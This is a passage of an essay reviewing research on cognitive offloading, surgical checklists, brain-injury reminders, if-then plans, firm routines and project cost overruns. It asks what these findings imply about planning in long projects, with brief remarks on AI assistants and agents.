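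The real difference is probably smaller. The estimate for mental turning comes from a pilot test in which three players judged whether two shapes matched, and it seems to include the time they took to look at the shapes and press a button. Kirsh and Maglio also accept that a second mental turn may be quicker than the first.

A player who works this way is still searching, since they try several options and choose one. But the screen produces each option and keeps it in view, so the player has less to imagine and remember.

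Highly skilled players may rarely do this. In *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise*, Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray (2011) analysed 173 games by 59 players, including tournament winners. They used several definitions to count moves that did nothing to bring a piece closer to its final place. Under the looser definitions, these moves were most common among players of modest skill. They almost disappeared among the best players. In one game of more than a million points, a player handled 1,281 pieces, turned one too far and turned five in both directions. Some of the weaker players' extra moves may have been changes of mind, which can't be distinguished from deliberate tests in game records.

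If experts really do make fewer test moves, practice may have made their mental search so fast that turning the piece no longer saves time. That would fit the four-in-a-row experiments, where practice helped players search deeper without taking longer. Destefano and colleagues think that people use whichever source of information is easier to use, in the head or in the world. *Shifting reliance between the internal and external world* (2024) supports this with a meta-analysis of 28 experiments, mostly on copying patterns. When looking back at the original became harder, people looked less and memorised more. So people who rely heavily on notes may be able to manage with fewer of them.

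### What people lose by relying on a record

People tend to remember less of what they can look up. In *Consequences of cognitive offloading* (2021), 172 people copied patterns, and some could look back at the original more easily than others. Those with easy access looked 3.6 times per pattern and finished in 49 seconds, while the others looked 2.3 times and took 55 seconds. The group with easy access scored slightly lower on a later test of which items they had seen, 10.6 against 10.9.

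Reminders may also deprive people of practice at remembering. *Relying on reminders could be weakening your memory skills* (Setionago, 2026) describes two experiments by Craig Fellers and Benjamin Storm. Participants did a word task while remembering two extra instructions, such as pressing the space bar at any word with three syllables. Some had a bold on-screen reminder of one instruction and almost never forgot that instruction. When the reminder disappeared, they remembered fewer instructions than people who had never had one.

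Other results are less discouraging. Gilbert and colleagues mention an experiment in which using reminders had no effect on unaided memory shortly afterwards. In *Age group and experience impact partial cognitive offloading* (2026), young adults who saved some words from a list remembered the unsaved ones better, but older adults did not. None of these experiments can show how years of using a calendar affect memory.

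On a long project, losing the record is probably a bigger danger than losing practice. According to *The benefits and potential costs of cognitive offloading for retrospective information* (2025), people who unexpectedly lose their notes do worse than people who relied on memory from the start. An altered record could do more harm than a missing one, because its owner may not notice the change. If someone secretly moved circle 7 from the left edge to the right, a participant who had stopped thinking about the instruction would probably drag it to the right.

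More is at stake with an AI assistant than with notes or reminders, because it can do the reasoning as well as store the result. Sendfull's *ep. 89. Cognitive Offloading to AI* describes an experiment in which some students practised with an unrestricted chatbot, some with a chatbot that gave hints instead of answers, and some without AI. Both AI groups did better during practice. When the researchers took the chatbots away, students who had used the unrestricted one did 17% worse than those who had practised without AI, while those who had received hints did no worse. Dolan (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?*, reports on a theoretical review suggesting that relying on AI can erode particular learned skills, but that basic mental abilities are probably more resilient.

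People may not realise how much an AI assistant contributes to their work. Renstrom (2026) describes a study in which people answered 20 reasoning questions from a law school admission test. Those who used AI scored about three points higher than those who didn't, but overestimated their own scores by about four points. A student who makes this mistake sees little reason to prepare for working without the assistant.

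### Whether a notebook counts as internal

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in "The Extended Mind" (1998) that a notebook can be part of a person's mind. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and looks up the address of a museum in a notebook he always carries. Otto trusts the notebook and uses it as other people use memory, so Clark and Chalmers conclude that he believes the museum is at that address even before he looks it up. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa developed the main objection, that a tool can be closely connected to someone's thinking without being part of it.

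This dispute affects what "internal" means in unified internal search. Suppose a student sketches five outlines for a thesis on paper, compares them and follows the best one. The whole search is internal if the paper counts as part of the student's mind, and partly external if it doesn't. The student does the same thing either way, so resolving the dispute wouldn't tell us whether long-horizon work requires search. For AI, it is clearer to use "internal" for what happens inside the trained model and to treat an agent's files as external. But an agent that wrote several plans in a file, compared them and used the best one to guide everything it did would still be searching over plans for the whole task, even if much of the search took place outside the model.

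## Field trials of checklists, pagers and if-then plans

Gilbert's circle task measures the effect of reminders over a few seconds, in a task invented for that purpose. Hospitals and rehabilitation clinics have added outside structure, such as checklists and pagers, to work people were already doing, and counted deaths, infections and forgotten tasks. Most of the tasks in these trials last only minutes or hours, but mistakes in them have real consequences.

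### Surgical checklists in eight hospitals

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a 19-item checklist from the World Health Organization in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. The surgical team goes through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Some items check a single step, such as whether the patient has had antibiotics in the past hour. Others make people talk to each other, such as when everyone gives their name and role, or when the surgeon says how long the operation should take and how much blood the patient may lose.

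The researchers followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and major complications (including deaths) from 11.0% to 7.0%. The share of patients who received all six tracked safety steps rose from 34% to 57%, so teams still missed at least one step for 43% of patients.

Results from two of the hospitals suggest that the checklist worked in more than one way. At one, the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. We would expect this if the checklist stopped people from skipping a step. At the other hospital, teams completed all six steps for 94% of patients both before and after adopting the checklist, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%.

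The six steps can't explain the second hospital's improvement. Team briefings might, since none of the eight hospitals had held them routinely before. The Hawthorne effect, in which people do better because they know someone is studying them, could also explain it. Haynes and colleagues found that an observer's presence in the operating room didn't account for the results, but the staff knew about the study even when no observer was present.

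### Catheter infections in Michigan

A central line is a tube that ends in or near the heart, and bacteria that enter along it can cause a fatal infection. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) describes a programme in 103 intensive care units, nearly all in Michigan. It promoted five procedures: washing hands, using full sterile barriers, cleaning the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, avoiding the groin where possible, and removing lines patients no longer needed.

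The average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use after 16 to 18 months. After adjusting for differences between hospitals, the researchers estimated a 66% reduction. The median unit went from 2.7 infections per 1,000 days to none, which is less impressive than it sounds because a typical unit had only about 450 catheter days in three months. At a rate of 1.4 per 1,000, such a unit would average 0.6 infections in that time and would have none in about half of all three-month periods by chance.

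Besides using the programme's famous checklist, each unit appointed a doctor and a nurse to lead the work, put the supplies together on one cart, and received regular reports of its infection rate. Staff stopped colleagues who skipped a step, except in emergencies. A reminder to use chlorhexidine helps only if the hospital supplies it, and before the programme only 13 of the 67 hospitals included it in their central-line kits. The researchers wrote to the chief executives, and six weeks later 43 hospitals had it on their carts.

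Pronovost and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of these parts, and they didn't measure how often staff followed the five procedures. Pronovost told American Medical News (2007) that the improvement might have come from greater attention to the problem rather than from the specific steps. The gains lasted, according to the US health research agency AHRQ, which funded the project. But when England introduced a similar programme a few years later, infections were already falling and did not fall faster after units received the training. In a before-and-after comparison, such a trend can easily look like an effect of the programme.

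### No clear benefit in Ontario

In 2010, the Canadian province of Ontario began to require hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared 109,341 operations at 101 hospitals before the checklists with 106,370 afterwards. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

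The study was large enough to rule out an effect like the one in the eight hospitals, where deaths fell by nearly half, but not a smaller one. The odds of death fell by 9%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. If the checklist caused the 0.06 percentage point fall in the death rate, it prevented about 64 deaths in three months.

One explanation is that staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. Lucian Leape, a patient safety researcher at Harvard, doubted such figures, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations. Compared with the period before the checklist, the odds of death were 77% lower for patients whose teams completed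 it and 57% higher for patients whose teams didn't use it at all. Teams probably skip the checklist in emergencies, when patients are more likely to die anyway, because skipping it is unlikely to make surgery more dangerous than it was before the checklist existed. The same bias would make completing the checklist look more effective than it was.

Teamwork is another possible explanation. Ontario didn't require team training, although nearly all the hospitals ran some kind of educational programme. Apart from the eight-hospital study, the studies that found large benefits combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much longer set of checklists.

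The earlier results may also have been partly luck. In Ontario, six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after introducing the checklist and three had significantly more. With 101 hospitals, about five should show a significant change in either direction by chance. Any of the six could have published an encouraging study, while the three would have had less reason to publish.

Urbach and colleagues pointed out that nobody had shown a benefit in a randomized trial. A Norwegian trial showed one in 2015. Surgical departments in two hospitals introduced the checklist in random order, which makes it easier to separate its effect from a general trend. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but that could have been chance. So a checklist can probably prevent a good deal of harm when a team uses it properly, but requiring hospitals to use one may achieve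 much less.

### Pagers and training after brain injury

People with brain injuries are a harder test for these aids than surgical teams, because the injury may have damaged their ability to act on an intention at the right time. The NeuroPage service sends them messages at prearranged times, such as a reminder to take medicine.

In the main trial, 143 people with problems of memory, planning, attention or organisation took turns using the pager. Some received it after two weeks, while the rest waited another seven weeks, which showed whether people would have improved without it. More than 80% of those who completed the trial were significantly more successful at everyday tasks, such as keeping appointments, when they had the pager. The pager helped without comparing plans or choosing goals, so for these tasks many people mainly lacked a prompt at the right moment.

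Most of those who benefited were still doing better seven weeks after they gave the pager back, perhaps because the tasks had become routine. But whether the gains lasted depended on what else the injury had damaged. *Compensatory strategies for acquired disorders of memory and planning* (2008) compared participants who had head injuries with 36 who had had strokes. The pager helped both groups. After giving it back, the head-injury group as a whole kept its gains, while the stroke group returned to where it had started. The stroke group had poorer executive function, meaning the ability to plan and control one's own actions, but they were also older and more recently injured. Among the people with head injuries, those with poorer executive function also kept less of the benefit. A pager can therefore supply missing prompts, but people with poor executive function may need it permanently.

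Goal management training tries to restore the ability itself. It teaches people to stop, define the main task, list the steps, learn them, and check whether they are doing what they planned. In *Rehabilitation of executive functioning*, Levine, Robertson and colleagues (2000) randomly assigned 30 people with head injuries to an hour of either this training or practice at reading and tracing mirror images. Everyone did three paper tasks before and after, such as marking certain kinds of words in a text.

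The goal management group did better on two of the three tasks. On one, they made fewer errors than before. On the other, the second version seems to have been harder, and only the comparison group made more errors. The goal management group also worked more slowly, perhaps because they took more care. However, the training had included practice on two of the tasks, so only one showed transfer to a new task, and it was another paper task done on the same day.

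Levine and colleagues also gave a longer version to K.F., a 35-year-old woman who had trouble cooking after a brain infection. The trainers turned recipes into checklists in a plastic wallet, so she could tick off each step and wipe the list clean. She reported difficulties with 8 of 10 recipes before training, 3 of 10 afterwards and 1 of 10 three months later. Across the 20 recipes after training, she had a problem with 1 of the 14 for which she used the checklist or told herself to "stop and think", and with 3 of the other 6. These results come from one person's diary, and she decided when to use a strategy, so the difference may partly reflect what she was cooking or how she felt that day.

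A later trial tested whether a prompt could help people without naming the task. Gracey, Fish and colleagues, in *A randomized controlled trial of Assisted Intention Monitoring*, gave people with brain injuries a short course of goal management training, followed by eight text messages a day at random times. Each message contained only the word "STOP", short for "stop, think, organise, plan". In the comparison condition, people received information about brain injury, played Tetris and got texts they were told to ignore.

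An earlier experiment had found that people made more of their scheduled phone calls on days with STOP messages. The trial in daily life found a small benefit at best. Of the 74 people who started, 59 finished, and they carried out 3.7 percentage points more of their intentions with the training and messages (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 7.4). The researchers found no significant difference when they compared everyone by the condition they were first assigned to.

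NeuroPage, which names the task, seems to help more than a STOP message, but the two trials measured success differently, so the size of the difference is uncertain. This bears on the idea that patients with frontal damage mainly need something to bring their goals back to mind. A STOP message does roughly that, but the person still has to remember what they meant to do, decide whether now is the time and start.

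### If-then plans

People can also prompt themselves without a pager or a list by forming an implementation intention, a plan of the form "if X happens, I will do Y". *Compensatory Strategies to Improve Functional Cognition Post-Stroke* gives the example of deciding to take medicine when brushing one's teeth in the morning. The plan links the situation to the action in memory, so the situation is more likely to trigger the action automatically.

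The driver who forgot the fish shows how this could work. In the earlier example, which used invented numbers, turning off ended up with an activation of 0.4 and going straight on with 0.6. Suppose the driver had decided before leaving, "If I reach the junction by the church, I will turn left." If that plan made the sight of the junction add 0.3 to the activation for turning, the total would be 0.7 and the driver would turn.

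A habit builds this kind of link through months of repetition, while an if-then plan tries to build it with one decision. The driver deliberates in advance, when there is time, and has little left to do at the junction. But the driver still has to foresee that things could go wrong at the junction, and a strong enough habit could still override the plan.

In 1997, Peter Gollwitzer and Veronika Brandstätter asked students to write a report on their Christmas Eve within two days of it. About three quarters of those who had planned when and where to write it did so on time, compared with about a third of the others. In 2006, Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests of such plans and found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations, which means the average person with a plan does better than about 74% of people without one.

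In 2024, Sheeran, Olivia Listrom and Gollwitzer published the largest recent analysis, which covers 642 tests. Average effects ranged from 0.27 to 0.66 standard deviations, depending on the kind of outcome. At the lower end, the average planner does better than about 61% of people without a plan. Plans worked better when they had an explicit if-then form, when people rehearsed them and when people were strongly motivated to reach the goal.

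Effects can be much smaller when researchers only suggest a plan to people in everyday life. In a trial at a large American company, a letter inviting employees to write down the date and time they planned to get a flu shot raised the vaccination rate from 33% to about 37%. That gain is useful for the price of a letter, but most people who didn't get vaccinated would have needed something else.

If-then plans may also change what people do without bringing them closer to their stated goals. The brain injury charity Headway summarises a small study by Hart and Vaccaro (2017), who sent such plans by text message to people with brain injuries. Recipients became more active in the community and their social relationships than the comparison group, but they did no better at reaching their goals.

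### Omissions, wrong goals and new situations

When these aids clearly helped, someone had usually worked out the right action beforehand, as in the circle task. Infection specialists had chosen the five procedures for central lines, and K.F.'s recipes came from a cookbook. The aid reminded people of the action at the right moment or made it harder to skip. This helps prevent missed steps and forgotten intentions, which can do a lot of damage in a long project if one missed step spoils the work that follows.

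Checklists and reminders don't correct a poor choice of goal. When a surgical team confirms the patient's name and the procedure, it can catch an operation on the wrong person but not one that the right person didn't need, because the check compares what the team is about to do with a decision someone has already made. A student with excellent reminders could still finish a thesis on a question that wasn't worth four years of work.

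It is less clear how much these aids help in new situations. The surgical checklist includes a step where the surgeon describes any critical or unexpected steps, which can prompt a team to think ahead about an unusual patient, but the team still has to do the thinking. A STOP message also prompts people to think, but people whose brain injuries had impaired their planning gained little from it. None of these trials measured whether people chose better goals or coped better with surprises, so the case for these limits rests more on how the aids work than on direct tests.

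## Routines as the memory of firms

A hospital can keep doing the same operations for decades while all its original staff retire. Firms that weave cloth or build aircraft also outlast their founders. Economics textbooks usually treat a firm as one rational person choosing what to do, as Winter (2016) complains in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, Nelson and Winter (1982) proposed an alternative in which routines guide much of what a firm does and nobody needs to know the whole plan.

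### Remembering by doing

Nelson and Winter think routines are to a firm what skills are to a person. When a person uses a skill, each step triggers the next, and the person can't fully explain how they do it. A typist who types "through" without thinking has to slow down to type it backwards. In a firm, different people do the steps, so one person's action has to prompt another's. When a half-built car reaches the next worker on an assembly line, its arrival allows that worker to do the next step and signals that it is time to start. Other signals come from clocks, gauges and orders in the post.

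Workers have to know how to do their own jobs and which signals call for which actions. As long as the firm keeps doing the same things, they don't need to know anyone else's job, and nobody has to be able to describe the whole process. Nelson and Winter suggest the process may be too complicated for any chief engineer to direct.

Most of this knowledge is in people's heads, but much of it is useful only in combination with what others know. A hand signal for "down a little more" does nothing unless the crane operator understands it. Firms also keep files and manuals, but Nelson and Winter argue that they preserve working knowledge mainly by using it, which they call remembering by doing. People therefore get worse at whatever the firm stops doing. The firm can hold drills for rare events, but these are expensive and less useful than real practice.

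Employees also have different interests, so a routine has to be one they will accept. The official day may start at nine, but little happens before half past, and everyone allows for that. Shop clerks might ignore customers if the manager never checked on them, but the manager checks now and then, and the clerks work as hard as that amount of checking makes them. Nelson and Winter call such arrangements a truce. People may reject what an outsider sees as an obvious improvement, because proposing it would look like an attempt to gain power.

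Nelson and Winter meant their theory for large organizations that produce much the same thing for years, and they say that research laboratories and consulting firms don't fit it neatly. A laboratory may have routines for ordering supplies and checking data, but its main product is supposed to be new. The theory fits a doctoral thesis poorly for the same reason.

Firms can also keep following a routine after the reason for it is gone. In *Organizational Learning*, Levitt and March (1988) argue that routines preserve the lessons of a firm's history but not the history itself. Suppose a foundry began leaving its castings to cool overnight because its alloy cracked when it cooled too fast. New workers can follow the rule without having seen a cracked casting, but they may keep following it after the foundry switches to an alloy that doesn't need it.

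Practice can also trap a firm in a poor method, which Levitt and March call a competency trap. Suppose an old method could produce at most 70 units a day and a new one 100. Workers who know the old method well produce 65 units with it, but 50 when they first try the new one. If the firm judges by that first trial, it will keep the old method and get even better at it. So a routine's survival for decades is weak evidence that it is good.

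### A card game for two

In *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory* (1994), Michael Cohen and Paul Bacdayan studied how routines form by asking pairs of people to play a card game. Egidi later repeated the experiment with 32 pairs, who played 40 hands each, and gives the game's rules in *Routines, Hierarchies of Problems, Procedural Behaviour* (1994).

The game uses the 2, 3 and 4 of hearts and of clubs. Each player holds one card. Two cards lie face down, one lies face up, and one lies on a spot called the target. The pair has to get the 2 of hearts onto the target, and earns more by finishing faster. On each turn, a player either swaps their card for one on the table or passes. One player, the colourkeeper, can swap with the target only if the two cards match in colour, and the other, the numberkeeper, only if they match in number. The players can't see each other's cards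 or tell each other what to do.

In one of Egidi's hands, the colourkeeper held the 2 of hearts and the numberkeeper the 4 of clubs. The 2 of clubs lay face up and the 3 of clubs was on the target. The shortest solution takes four moves:

1. The colourkeeper swaps the 2 of hearts for the face-up 2 of clubs.
2. The numberkeeper swaps the 4 of clubs for the 2 of hearts.
3. The colourkeeper swaps the 2 of clubs for the 3 of clubs on the target.
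4. The numberkeeper swaps the 2 of hearts for the 2 of clubs on the target.

In Cohen and Bacdayan's card-game experiment, pairs of players developed patterns in which each move set up the next. With practice, they became faster and more reliable and repeated the same sequences, but they sometimes used a familiar sequence on hands where it was inefficient.

The same hand shows how this could happen. A pair might have learned to replace the 3 of clubs with the 3 of hearts first. The colourkeeper would then pass while the numberkeeper looked for the 3 of hearts among the face-down cards. This takes five moves if the numberkeeper picks the right card on the first try and seven otherwise. Some of Egidi's pairs took the seven-move route, although we can't tell from one hand whether they did so from habit.

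Cohen and Bacdayan concluded that each player stores their own part of the routine in procedural memory, the memory for how to do things. It works fairly automatically and is hard to put into words. The players' speed and repetition fit this idea. So does their use of familiar sequences in hands where the cards on the table allowed a shorter solution, which someone reasoning afresh from the rules should notice more often.

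This evidence is indirect, because players may also have had a good reason to stick to a slow sequence. They couldn't discuss a change, and an unexpected move might have confused the partner and lost more time than it saved. Cohen (2012) still held a similar view nearly two decades later, arguing that organizational routines are distinctive because they rest on individual habits.

Egidi doubts that players could have memorised whole routines, because there were too many different deals. Even at the start of one hand, the three cards a player couldn't see could be arranged in six ways. Players seemed instead to remember a few personal if-then rules, such as putting a card face up when the partner needs it, and to produce the routines from these. They often ignored information they had and didn't work out a complete strategy, but they still had to think ahead a little to work out intermediate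 goals.

Friedrich Hayek remarked that an order can look "as if it were made according to a single plan" when nobody has planned it, and Egidi applies this remark to these routines. Someone who saw only the cards moving could easily conclude that one player was directing both hands.

### Fixing a ship's position

In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins describes a larger team working under more pressure, on the bridge of a US Navy helicopter carrier that he calls the *Palau*. Near a harbour, up to ten people work out where the ship is, usually every three minutes. Charles Bazerman summarises the cycle in a review of the book for *Review Symposium* (1996):

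1. At a signal over the intercom, sailors on the two sides of the ship sight three landmarks and read out the bearings, which are the directions to them.
2. A recorder writes the bearings in a log and repeats them aloud.
3. A plotter draws a line on the chart for each bearing. The lines form a small triangle, and the ship is inside it.
4. Meanwhile, another sailor measures the depth of the water, and the navigator and an assistant check the results.

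The sailor taking a bearing only has to find a landmark and read a number at the right moment. The plotter turns the numbers into a position without seeing the landmarks. Even the navigator, who understands the whole process, isn't aware of everything happening at any one moment.

However, the sailors know more about each other's jobs than Nelson and Winter's theory requires. Seifert and Hutchins, in *Learning from Error*, recorded surprisingly many mistakes by navigation teams, but the teams caught nearly all of them. Sailors start by taking bearings and move on to recording and plotting, so the person who receives a wrong number has usually done the job that produced it. The method also exposes errors. Two lines fix a position, but a third helps reveal an error, because a bad bearing enlarges the triangle that the three lines form. An error of 10 degrees in the bearing of a landmark two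 miles away moves the line by about a third of a mile.

A team can also find a new way of working without anyone designing it. Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, studied a ship's crew who had to do extra arithmetic for each bearing after the gyrocompass failed. He found that the crew consciously thought about some of the changes they made, but their new division of labour came from people adjusting to what their own part of the task seemed to require. Hutchins argues that the team was using the solution before any of its members understood it.

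The ship study is good evidence that a group can complete a complicated calculation when nobody does all of it, but it is weaker evidence about plans. One person usually navigates alone in open water, so the team divides the work near land because of time pressure, not because the problem is too complicated for one person to understand. The team also only works out where the ship is and where it is heading. Another officer uses that information to decide where it should go.

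### Management practices in Indian textile plants

*Does Management Matter* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomized trial in large Indian textile firms. Some plants received free help with new management routines, such as recording defects and holding daily meetings, while comparison plants received only a diagnosis of their problems. The new routines raised productivity by 17% in the first year, and within three years the firms that received help had opened more plants.

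According to the Innovation Growth Lab, which collects trials of this kind, defects fell by about a third and inventory by about a sixth. Annual profits rose by about $325,000 per plant. The consultants estimated that the work would have cost about $250,000 at normal prices, so it would have paid for itself in roughly nine months.

J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India* suggests that the firms hadn't already adopted these profitable practices because they lacked information, though it calls the evidence speculative. Despite years of running the plants, managers apparently doubted that simple practices such as measuring defects would raise profits, and had often never heard of others, such as daily factory meetings.

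Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned to the plants nine years after the experiment for *Do Management Interventions Last* (2020). The original plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but still used far more of them than the comparison plants. Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firms, but few to other firms. The most common reasons people gave for dropping a practice included managers leaving and directors lacking time.

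Many of the routines outlasted the consultants by years, but some seem to have depended on a particular person insisting on them. The follow-up provides weaker evidence on whether the benefits lasted. The Innovation Growth Lab reports 26.7% more looms per employee in the firms that had received help. But Bloom and colleagues note in their World Bank brief (2018) that neither the rise in looms nor the fall in workers was statistically significant. With only 17 firms in the trial, even a large difference could be due to chance.

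### Forgetting how to build an aircraft

If firms remember by doing, they should forget when they stop. Aircraft production is a good place to look, because manufacturers record how much labour each aircraft takes. Levitt and March describe a pattern that researchers first found there in the 1930s. If the first airframe takes C₁ of labour, the nth takes roughly

Cₙ = C₁ × n^(−a)

where a measures how quickly the firm learns. With a = 0.32, labour falls by about 20% each time the total number built doubles.

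This formula counts an aircraft built ten years ago as much as one built last month. In 2000, the economist Lanier Benkard tested that assumption against Lockheed's records for the L-1011 TriStar, an airliner whose production fell sharply in the 1970s and later recovered. The labour needed per aircraft did not keep falling as the formula predicts. Benkard estimated that Lockheed lost about 4% of its accumulated experience each month, or 39% a year, unless new production replaced it.

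If a factory builds 100 aircraft and then stops for a year, at Benkard's rate it restarts with the experience of a factory that has built 61. With a = 0.32, its next aircraft needs about 17% more labour than it would have without the break.

Lockheed also introduced a new version of the TriStar, which took extra labour for reasons other than forgetting. Benkard's model allowed for this, but its estimate of forgetting depends on how well it separated the two effects. The company still had its drawings, so it probably lost the skill and coordination of people it had laid off or moved to other jobs, as Nelson and Winter's theory would predict. A long pause in a project can therefore raise costs even when the written records survive.

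### Who changes the routines

Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland argued in 2003 that theories like Nelson and Winter's treat routines as too fixed. They distinguished people's general idea of a routine from what people do each time they carry it out. Everyone in an office may agree that hiring means advertising, interviewing and choosing, but they do it a little differently each time, and a change that works can alter the general idea. In an earlier study of a university housing office, Feldman found that staff kept changing their routines, such as the one for moving students in each autumn, because they saw problems or better possibilities.

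This objection weakens the comparison with automatic skills more than the claim that firms can act without anyone knowing the whole plan. If each person improves their own part, a routine can change a great deal over twenty years without anyone designing the result. The navigation team did something similar after its gyrocompass failed. But such changes require people to notice problems and think about what they are doing, so routines don't remove the need for thought.

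Another objection is that someone has to decide which routines to try. In *Bounded Rationality and Tacit Knowledge in the Organizational Capabilities Approach*, Foss (2002) argues that Nelson and Winter pay too little attention to individuals and their deliberate choices. Giovanni Gavetti and Daniel Levinthal made a related point in 2000 with computer simulations of firms whose managers had a simplified picture of the business.

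Suppose a firm has to make ten yes-or-no decisions about how to operate, and the value of each depends on the others. There are 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, too many to try. A manager whose mental model includes only three of the decisions sees 2^3 = 8 broad options, each covering 128 combinations. The manager picks the option that looks best on average, and the firm then changes one detail at a time and keeps whatever helps. In Gavetti and Levinthal's simulations, even a crude model helped, because it started the firm's trial and error in a promising area.

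The simulations assume that the manager's picture is simplified but roughly right, and real managers may be badly wrong. Still, a forward-looking choice made a difference in the Indian trial. The consultants had an idea of what a well-run plant looked like, and the plants improved when they followed it.

I think this objection weakens the original claim. Nobody at Lockheed could have planned every action needed to build a TriStar, and nobody had to. But managers had to decide to develop the aircraft before there was any routine for building it. They could do that by looking only a few large steps ahead, such as designing it, finding buyers and starting production. A firm's history over several decades may therefore contain many rough plans by different people, with routines filling in the details and keeping the work going between plans.

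## Records of how projects overrun their plans

Firms and governments usually estimate what a large project will cost and when it will finish before they approve it. Researchers can later compare these estimates with the actual cost and finish date, which gives a rough test of how well people plan years ahead.

### The inside view and the outside view

Kahneman and Tversky named the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction*, a 1977 report that they published as a paper in 1979. They argued that planners usually imagine the steps of their own project and neglect how long similar projects took. Psychologists now call predicting from a project's own steps the inside view, and predicting from similar projects the outside view.

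The inside view tends to produce dates that are too early because a project can run late in many ways. A building finishes on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Suppose ten independent problems each have a 10% chance of delaying it. The builder will probably avoid any particular one, but the chance of avoiding all ten is only 0.9^10, or about 35%. People often add some slack for such problems, but Kahneman and Tversky thought they usually add too little because they start from the original estimate and don't adjust it enough.

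*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells Kahneman's story about a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Each member estimated how long the team still needed, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. When asked how similar teams had done, the team's curriculum expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. The expert hadn't used this information in the first estimate. The team carried on and finished eight years later, but schools rarely used the curriculum.

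### Student theses

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 Canadian undergraduates in their final term when they would hand in their honours theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took 55. When asked to assume that everything went as badly as it could, they predicted an average of 49 days, and fewer than half finished by the dates they gave. The true delay was longer, because the averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later.

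Students who expected to take longer than others generally did (a correlation of 0.77), but nearly all of them underestimated how long they would need.

In another study, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. About 71% of their thoughts were plans for doing the work, 3% were about problems that might come up, and 7% were about past projects. This is consistent with people taking the inside view, although students who mentioned past projects were not clearly more accurate.

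An experiment with a one-hour computer assignment tested the idea more directly. Some students first recalled when they usually finished such work, which was about a day before the deadline. They still predicted 5.3 days on average and took 6.3. Others also had to describe how they might end up finishing this assignment at their usual time. They predicted 7.0 days on average and took 7.0. This exercise removed the bias, but individual predictions were still wrong by 1.9 days on average, about the same as for students who hadn't thought about the past at all.

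### Overruns on large projects

Bent Flyvbjerg has spent decades collecting records of large projects. His database covers more than 16,000 projects in 136 countries, going back to 1910, according to *Why do large projects go over budget?* in strategy+business. Flyvbjerg and Gardner report in *How Big Things Get Done* that nearly 48% finished on budget, 8.5% finished on budget and on time, and 0.5% also delivered the benefits planners had promised.

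These percentages count a project that ran 1% over budget as a failure, so the size of the overruns matters too. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, compare costs for 11,011 projects. They adjust for inflation and measure from the final decision to invest. Some of their results are:

| Project type | Projects | Average overrun | Share more than 50% over budget |
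|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| IT | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |

Almost half of the projects are IT projects, so any figure for projects in general depends heavily on the mix of project types. IT projects have a much higher average overrun than rail projects, even though a smaller share of them go more than 50% over. A few very large overruns must be pulling the IT average up.

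Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, studied 5,392 IT projects. The median project came in on budget, and underruns were about as common as overruns. But very large overruns raised the mean cost to 1.8 times the estimate. In the most extreme case, a small customization budgeted at $1,500 cost $425,000.

Overruns in the sample roughly follow a power law, in which extreme values are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution. Among projects that cost more than twice their estimate, the fitted curve implies that the share costing more than x times the estimate is

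(x / 2)^(−1.3)

This gives 12% for ten times the estimate and 5% for twenty times. A manager who has seen only ordinary overruns could easily conclude that a twentyfold one is impossible. The researchers suggest that such overruns happen because the parts of an IT system depend on each other, so fixing one part can break several others. Their computer simulation of this process produced a similar pattern, which shows that the process could cause such overruns but not that it caused the real ones.

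Only 29 of the 367 firms that the researchers approached took part in the IT study, and the sample leaves out cancelled projects. Firms that keep good records and agree to share them probably manage projects better than most, so overruns in general may be worse than the study shows.

### Why forecasts are too low

Honest optimism probably explains much of the error in the student studies. The students had little to gain by misleading a psychologist, and telling them that someone would check their accuracy did not change the bias. Wishful thinking may also contribute. According to *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy*, paying people for accurate predictions reduces the error, while paying them to finish quickly increases it.

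City governments have more to gain from a low estimate. Flyvbjerg argues that planners often understate costs deliberately to win approval, and cites project managers who say this is common when cities compete for national money to build railways. Flyvbjerg also argues that honest mistakes should have shrunk with experience, but cost forecasts for transport projects didn't improve in 70 years. This second argument is weaker, because people can repeat an honest mistake for a long time, as the students did.

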